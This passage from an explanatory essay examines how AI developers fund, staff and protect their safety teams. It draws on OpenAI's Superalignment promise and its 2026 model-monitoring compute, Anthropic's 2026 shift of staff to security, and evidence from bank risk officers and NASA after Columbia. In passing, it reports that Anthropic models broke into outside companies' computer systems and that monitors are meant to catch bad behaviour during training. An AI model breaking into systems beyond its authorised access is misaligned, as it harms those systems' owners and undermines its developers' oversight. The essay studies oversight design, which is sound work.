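A different reporting line might not have helped either. Murati had authority over both the researchers and the commercial team, and she took part in the refusals. Kahn's article does not show whether anyone took the dispute to Altman.

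The promise had no published enforcement terms. OpenAI didn't name anyone who would have to approve giving the team less, and it set no yearly minimum. One source said the team never learned whether to expect 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. Under the second schedule, OpenAI couldn't have broken the promise until the fourth year, but it disbanded the team in the first year. Because OpenAI budgeted quarterly, the team would also have had to argue successfully for its share 16 times in four years.

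Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some may have been disappointed members of the team. He also doesn't report how often executives refused other teams' requests. If everyone at OpenAI was short of chips, the refusals are weaker evidence of how its leaders valued safety, though a ring-fence is mainly useful during a shortage.

### What companies have disclosed since

Current figures for safety staff at the five large developers are hard to find, and figures for safety spending are even harder to find. One older estimate comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that the number of people working there on the safety of future, more powerful AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16 during 2024. He had left in April, four months before the article, so he probably relied partly on former colleagues. His count leaves out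 people who worked on the safety of current products.

In August 2026 OpenAI published a figure that is easy to confuse with the 2023 promise. OpenAI's software now monitors its most capable models as they work, and *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that this takes computing power equal to roughly 20% of "the inference compute being monitored". Inference is running a model, as opposed to training it. If Larkfield monitored 30 units of inference, the monitoring would take about 6 more. OpenAI has not disclosed how much of its total computing power it monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, so outsiders can't work out how much computing power the monitoring takes in total.

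The monitoring has some protection that the Superalignment team lacked. OpenAI requires it for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools, for every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. A research head who expands this kind of training has to pay for more monitoring, and can't cut the monitoring to cover an overrun without breaking the rule. But OpenAI made the rule and can relax it. The money also goes toward catching bad behavior rather than finding out how to build a model that behaves well.

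Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide effort to strengthen the company's defenses, which its security team began directing in early April 2026. Anthropic temporarily moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. By early summer, most teams had met the criteria for returning to their earlier work. Anthropic published the account on August 31, after the July disclosure that its models had broken into real computer systems.

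At Larkfield, Farah needed Ana's support to take engineers from Chloe and researchers from Ben. Anthropic does not say who approved the transfer, but Daniela Amodei, as president, is a likely candidate.

Exit criteria are harder to game than a percentage, because a manager can meet a 20% target by relabeling other work but can't as easily pretend that a team has closed a security hole. The criteria still depend on the judgment of whoever decides they have been met, and Anthropic has not published them. The transfer also doesn't measure safety spending in the usual sense, since reliability work may mostly keep the service running for customers.

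Anthropic admits that even with the extra staff, the effort missed evaluations, especially those in outside companies' systems, where the incidents it disclosed in July took place.

The same post shows how a safety team can fall behind even if it keeps all its staff. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments (simulated tasks that a model practices on) faster than it could check them. It froze changes to the environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them as faulty. If Ben doubles his output and Farah's staff stays the same, she has half as much time for each check, even though her budget hasn't changed.

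A company can also cut testing time without cutting the safety budget. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days, according to Obsolete. An OpenAI spokesperson called its safety practices "really rigorous" and suggested that such descriptions were unfair. In August 2026, by contrast, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its newest models intended for release for two weeks while it improved its safeguards.

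The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) of the EU's code of practice requires companies that sign it to give the people responsible for managing severe risks appropriate resources, including staff, money and computing power, but it sets no percentage. If Ben took 8 of Farah's 10 units, a regulator would have to argue that the remaining 2 were not "appropriate", and Larkfield would know far more than the regulator about what Farah's tests needed.

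### Aleksander Madry's reassignment

A company can also weaken safety work by moving the person in charge of it. Aleksander Madry, an MIT professor, led OpenAI's Preparedness team until July 2024, when the company reassigned him. According to Kaur and Biswas in *OpenAI assigns new project to AI safety leader Madry in revamp*, Altman said Madry was starting a "very important research project". Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Lilian Weng would take over the team as part of "unifying our safety work". A spokesperson said Madry would have a bigger role in the research organization.

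OpenAI had not announced Madry's move before The Information reported it. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Madry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". If so, moving him was a loss for OpenAI's safety work, even if the project he moved to was important and he was the best person for it.

Madry did not respond to Reuters. It is unclear whether he asked for the move, accepted it or had no choice, and whether the board knew about it in advance. Eight weeks earlier, he had joined the board's new Safety and Security Committee, which at that time could only make recommendations.

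Candela left the Preparedness job within a year, also without an announcement from the company. He described his next role as an internship on a healthcare team and said he wanted to get back to building things, so the move sounds voluntary. None of the three heads of Preparedness, counting Scandinaro, kept the title for a full year. Even when the departure is voluntary, a leader with so little time can hardly build a team, win a budget and learn which executives to press.

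A rule against dismissing safety leaders would not have covered Madry, who stayed at OpenAI in what the company called a bigger role. If Ana needed approval from Larkfield's board to dismiss Farah, she could still put Farah in charge of an exciting research project and give the safety job to someone more agreeable. To prevent that, the rule would have to require board approval for any removal from the post, including a promotion.

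A reasonable objection to such a rule is that companies need to move talented people around, and a safety leader may be tired of the job or bad at it. Directors could deal with this by talking to Farah without Ana present. If Farah wants to go, they can agree the same day.

The rule would also help when the reason for a dismissal is disputed, as in Beiermeister's case and those of the three researchers dismissed in October 2026, because directors could see evidence that the company won't publish. But a board can't review every personnel decision, so the rule would probably cover only the safety leader and perhaps a few deputies. It most likely wouldn't have protected Korbak, Wang or Balesni.

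It is not publicly known whether any of the five companies needs its board's approval to remove a safety leader. OpenAI's agreement with California and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy don't require it, but unpublished documents might.

A fixed term is another way to protect a job. In 2025 an OpenAI spokesperson said the leaders of its Safety Advisory Group, the management committee that judges dangerous capabilities, served one-year terms in rotation. The company wanted to balance experience with fresh perspectives. A one-year term protects its holder only if nobody can end it early, and it is unclear whether anyone at OpenAI can. A short term also means that a chair who rejects an executive's safeguards may, within months, be looking for a job in that executive's department.

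### Pay and shares

Senior employees at AI companies can receive much of their pay in shares, so whoever controls those shares has power over the employees even after they leave. Until 2024, OpenAI made departing employees sign agreements that let it take back shares they had already earned if they criticized the company, and they could not mention that the clause existed. Some of Kahn's sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their shares.

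Altman said he had not known about the clause and was "genuinely embarrassed" by it. He said OpenAI had never used it and was changing its exit paperwork. But a threat like this can keep people quiet even if the company never carries it out.

The senators also asked whether OpenAI could punish critics by excluding them from tender offers, which give employees of a private company a chance to sell their shares. OpenAI replied that it had never canceled anyone's vested shares. That did not answer the question, because an employee can keep vested shares and still be unable to sell them.

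Owning shares can also influence a safety leader even if nobody threatens her. If Farah owns $4 million of Larkfield stock and delaying a launch lowers the price by 1%, recommending the delay costs her $40,000. A disaster would cost her far more, so the shares also give her a reason to be careful, but she can sell after a successful launch and before a disaster. Larkfield could make her wait several years to sell, or pay her more in cash. In any case, it should not let Ben and Chloe decide how many shares she gets, because she may have to delay their launches.

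## Evidence from banks and spaceflight on where risk officers report

Nobody seems to have published a study of whether an AI developer's reporting lines affect the safety of its models. Such a study would be hard to do because there are few large developers and they reorganize often. OpenAI's head of safety systems appears to have reported to Altman, then Chen, then Glaese in 2026. If one of the company's models causes an accident next year, a researcher will struggle to tell which of these reporting lines contributed to it.

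Banks are easier to study because the United States has hundreds of listed banks, the larger ones describe their risk management in annual reports, and the same financial crisis hit all of them in 2007 and 2008. A bank's chief risk officer also does roughly what Ivan does at Larkfield, monitoring and challenging colleagues who earn money by taking risks.

### Risk officers who reported to the board

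Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, come closest to measuring the effect of the reporting line itself. They looked up whom the chief risk officer reported to in 2006 at 85 fairly large US banks, then compared the banks' share returns from July 2007 to December 2008, adjusting for size, capital, lending and the makeup of the board, among other things.

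Stock returns were about 24 percentage points higher at banks whose risk officer reported to the board, and about 28 points lower at banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive, than at banks with neither arrangement. The average bank in the group lost 26%. If $100 of shares in an otherwise typical bank fell to $74, the estimates imply about $98 with a risk officer under the board and $46 with one under the chief executive. Profits showed the same pattern.

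These effects are so large that they are hard to believe, and they depend on very few banks. Only seven of the 85 had a risk officer who reported to the board, and six had one who reported to the chief executive. The other 72 had some other arrangement or no chief risk officer. The 95% confidence intervals are wide, from about 7 to 41 points for the advantage of reporting to the board and from almost nothing to about 55 points for the disadvantage of reporting to the chief executive.

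The pattern did hold when the researchers extended the crisis period to March 2009 and when they accounted for each bank's performance in an earlier crisis in 1998. Differences in seniority don't easily explain it, because all six of the risk officers who reported to a chief executive sat on their bank's executive board, as did five of the seven who reported to the board of directors.

But Aebi and colleagues acknowledge that the banks may have differed in ways they couldn't measure. They also warn that a risk officer who reports to the board may lower a bank's returns in normal years, when caution can mean missing profitable opportunities.

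Their figures also suggest that a board committee does little good if it rarely meets. Banks with a risk committee did about 31 points worse than banks without one, but each meeting per year was associated with an improvement of about 5 points. On those numbers, banks with a committee did better than banks without one only if the committee met more than six times a year, and the average committee met four times.

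### Powerful risk officers and extreme losses

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied the power of risk managers rather than their reporting lines. They followed 72 US bank holding companies, which together held 78% of the banking system's assets in 2007, from 1995 to 2010. They gave each company a yearly score based on six facts:

- whether it had a chief risk officer
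- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether that person was among the five best-paid executives
- how that person's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in finance
- whether the committee met more often than average.

A company's extreme losses were the average fall in its shares on the worst 5% of trading days in each year, roughly a dozen days. The average was 4.7% a day. A company that scored one standard deviation higher (clearly stronger, but not exceptional) had extreme losses between 5.4% and 13.2% smaller, depending on the method, so it lost about 4.1% to 4.4% on those days instead of 4.7%. In the crisis years, its extreme losses were 10.6% smaller.

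This effect is much smaller than the one Aebi and colleagues found, and more believable. The 13.2% figure comes from comparing each company with itself in other years, so a permanently cautious culture can't explain it. But a company that became more cautious could have strengthened its risk management and cut its risks at the same time. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to rule this out by using changes at other companies of similar size to predict each company's score. The result held, but they still think both explanations are partly true.

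The study offers little evidence about who should manage Ivan, since two banks could get the same score with different reporting lines. It offers more evidence about whether he needs high rank and attentive directors. When the researchers separated the risk officer's relative pay from the quality of the board committee, the smaller losses in the crisis seemed to come mainly from the committee. Over the full period, neither had a clear effect by itself once they compared each company with its own past.

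### More risk officers, more derivatives

Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin (2017) reached a more discouraging conclusion in *The Hazards of Expert Control*. They studied banks' use of derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as a share price or a borrower's ability to repay. Around the turn of the century, regulators began pressing banks to control their risks, and many banks responded by appointing a chief risk officer. These banks' holdings of new and complex derivatives then rose sharply.

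The sample was the 157 largest US banks from 1995 to 2010. According to a summary by the University of Toronto, where Pernell worked, banks with a chief risk officer were "substantially more likely" to use the riskiest kinds of derivatives. The summary gives no figure. These banks were no more likely to use older and safer kinds, such as futures, which suggests that they were not simply using more derivatives of every kind.

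Pernell and her colleagues give two explanations. One is that risk managers had come to see their job differently. They lost influence during the 1990s boom, when few executives worried about disaster, and began to present themselves as people who could help a bank earn more for each unit of risk. A risk officer with that aim may see a new derivative as a good tool.

The other explanation is what psychologists call moral licensing, in which doing something responsible makes people feel freer to act less responsibly afterward. Once a bank had a senior executive in charge of risk, managers in other departments may have felt less need to watch their own risks.

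Neither explanation easily accounts for Canada, where many banks also appointed chief risk officers before the crisis but had far less trouble with derivatives. Pernell suggests that Canadian risk officers may have had different aims, or that chief executives and investors there controlled them better.

### When the law required a risk officer

Banks chose their own arrangements, which is a problem for all three studies. After the crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act and the rules made under it took away some of that choice. Banks with at least $10 billion in assets had to set up a board risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion also had to appoint a chief risk officer. The officer had to report directly to both the chief executive and the committee, which resembles the split reporting line Larkfield could give Farah.

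*Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) used data on 94 banks from 2005 to 2015. In a natural experiment, it compared 14 banks that had to set up a risk committee because of the law with 38 that already had one. Risk, measured by how much the share price moved from day to day, fell in both groups, but it did not fall further in the 14 banks that had to set up a committee.

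Share prices at the banks that had to appoint a risk officer became more volatile relative to the comparison group, by about 23% of the typical level. But there were only four such banks, and the effect disappeared when the researchers left out 2008 and 2009. Share prices at banks that already had a risk officer or committee had been more volatile in those years, so their volatility had further to fall afterward. The later journal version, *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk*, reports no evidence that either requirement affected risk.

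The researchers could not tell from public filings whether each risk officer reported to both superiors, so they tested whether having a risk officer matters. Their result does not show whether the dual reporting line would help if banks took it seriously. They also cite a 2015 study by Hines and Peters, which concluded that risk committees set up voluntarily by financial companies had a largely symbolic effect.

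### Why the findings conflict

The studies disagree less than they seem to, because they compare different things:

| Study | What differed between the banks | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aebi and colleagues | Whom the risk officer reported to | Share returns and profits in the crisis | Better under the board, worse under the chief executive |
| Ellul and Yerramilli | Power of the risk officer and activity of the committee | Losses on the worst days | Smaller where risk management was stronger |
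| Pernell, Jung and Dobbin | Whether the bank had a risk officer | Use of risky derivatives | More use |
| Balasubramanyan and colleagues | Whether the law forced the bank to add a committee or officer | Daily swings in the share price | No reliable effect |

A bank can appoint a risk officer without giving the officer any say over what its traders do. The two studies that looked only at whether a bank had a risk officer found no benefit, while the two that looked at the officer's power or whom the officer reported to did find one. These results fit the idea that appointing a risk officer does little by itself, but four studies are too few to establish it.

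Even counting risk officers is hard, because researchers define the role differently. Ellul and Yerramilli counted chief credit officers and chief compliance officers whose job covered the whole company, and by that definition every company in their sample had a risk officer by 2008. Balasubramanyan and colleagues required the word "risk" in the title, so some of their four banks may already have had someone doing the work under another name, in which case the law changed very little.

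Comparisons between banks can also mislead because banks choose their own reporting lines. Suppose ten careful banks each lose 20% in a crisis and ten reckless ones each lose 50%, wherever their risk officers report. Eight of the careful banks have their risk officer report to the board, but only two of the reckless ones do. Banks with a line to the board then lose 26% on average, and the others lose 44%. A researcher who can't tell which banks are careful will wrongly credit the reporting line with an 18-point benefit.

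Selection can work in the other direction too. Ellul and Yerramilli found stronger risk management at companies with larger derivatives trading businesses, probably because those companies needed it more. A bank that plans to trade more derivatives may hire a risk officer to prepare, so the hire and the growth in trading will happen at about the same time even if the officer did nothing to encourage the trading.

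Moral licensing would be a real effect, though. It could make Ben careless once Ivan is checking his work, whoever Ivan reports to.

Who a risk officer reports to may still affect what the officer tries to achieve. A chief executive who wants growth has reason to pick a risk officer who promises higher returns for the same risk, and to reward the officer for delivering them. This is a guess, but it would connect the low returns that Aebi and colleagues found where risk officers reported to chief executives with Pernell's account of what risk officers wanted.

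### NASA's safety staff before and after Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke apart on its return to Earth on February 1, 2003, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and damaged the left wing. Engineers had asked for pictures of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not obtain them.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's August 2003 report blamed the loss of the shuttle on both the foam that struck its wing and NASA's organization. The shuttle program paid for much of the safety work meant to check it, and the safety staff could not do detailed analyses of their own. The board concluded that cost and schedule pressure could influence safety discussions without anyone intending it.

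Safety representatives attended the meetings about the foam but, according to the report, went along with the analysis instead of challenging it. Having the access that supporters of integration at AI companies value was not enough to make them speak up. It is impossible to know whether independent funding would have done so. The engineers who did raise the alarm worked outside the safety organization.

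After the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a presidential commission recommended that NASA set up a safety office with direct authority over safety work throughout the agency. NASA created an office at headquarters, but investigators of the 2003 loss of the shuttle Columbia found that it lacked that authority. Safety staff in the field still depended on the programs and centers where they worked.

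The investigators therefore recommended two changes. First, the headquarters safety office should have its own resources and direct authority over the shuttle program's safety staff. Second, NASA should set up an independent technical authority, which would be responsible for the technical requirements and decide on every request to waive one. Headquarters would fund this authority directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

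At Larkfield, this would stop Ben from approving an exception to the hacking limit for his own model, or from asking Ana for one when the launch date was close. He would have to ask an engineer whose pay came from elsewhere and who would lose nothing if the launch slipped.

NASA gave this authority to its chief engineer, who delegated it to specialists. In 2006 it replaced that system with one based in its research and flight centers. Engineering, safety and medical staff there hold technical authority and report upward separately from project managers. If a project manager and a technical authority disagree, each can take the dispute up their own chain, as far as the NASA administrator. NASA's rules still require that technical authorities be funded independently of the projects they check.

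The new arrangement was soon tested when NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both declined to approve a July 2006 shuttle launch because they were still worried about foam. The administrator, Michael Griffin, heard their objections and decided to launch anyway. He reasoned that if foam damaged the shuttle, the crew could wait at the space station for rescue. The shuttle returned safely, but that does not show that the risk was acceptable.

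So the disagreement reached the person with authority to settle it, unlike the request for pictures in 2003. A separate chain of command can ensure this, but it can't make that person agree. NASA's experience also doesn't show whether the separate chain reduced accidents, because shuttle accidents were too rare to compare rates before and after the change, and NASA improved the fuel tank and its inspections in the same years.

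### What carries over to AI developers

The conflict of interest carries over most easily to AI developers, because Ben's power over Farah's pay has the same effect whether she checks loans, heat shields or language models. There is also no obvious reason why a committee that seldom meets would work better at an AI developer than at a bank.

The size of the effects found in banks can't be applied to AI developers. Bank researchers can use share prices, profits and unpaid loans, which everyone measures in much the same way, but AI developers have no agreed measure of how dangerous their models are. Incident counts depend on how hard a company looks for incidents and how much it discloses, so a developer with an independent safety leader might report more incidents because she finds and discloses more of them.

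Share prices would be a poor substitute even after more developers go public. A bank's shareholders bear much of the loss when its bets fail, although governments sometimes bear the rest. But most of the harm from an AI disaster would fall on outsiders, so a reporting line could protect investors well while doing little to protect the public.

Another difficulty is that the benefits may appear only in a crisis. Ellul and Yerramilli found that strong risk management went with higher share returns in the crisis years but not in other years. An AI developer with a weak arrangement could therefore have several good years while its executives saw little evidence that anything was wrong. Banks have had several crises to learn from, but those hit hardest in 1998 did not strengthen their risk management more than others did.

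The biggest practical difference between AI developers and banks or NASA may be the supply of experts. A bank that wants an independent risk officer can hire from hundreds of other banks, and NASA can use engineers from its centers who don't work for the project. Far fewer people can find the flaws in a frontier model's tests, and many of them work in research teams like Ben's. If a developer copied NASA's separate funding without finding such people, its risk office would be independent but unable to tell when Ben was wrong.

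Expertise doesn't guarantee caution either. Aebi and colleagues found that banks with more finance professionals on their boards, if anything, tended to do worse in the crisis. They cite other research in which banks with such boards took more risk before the crisis and did better until it began. Directors who understood the business may have been more confident about the risks it took. An AI researcher on a board could similarly be more eager to see the next model, even if quicker to spot a bad test.
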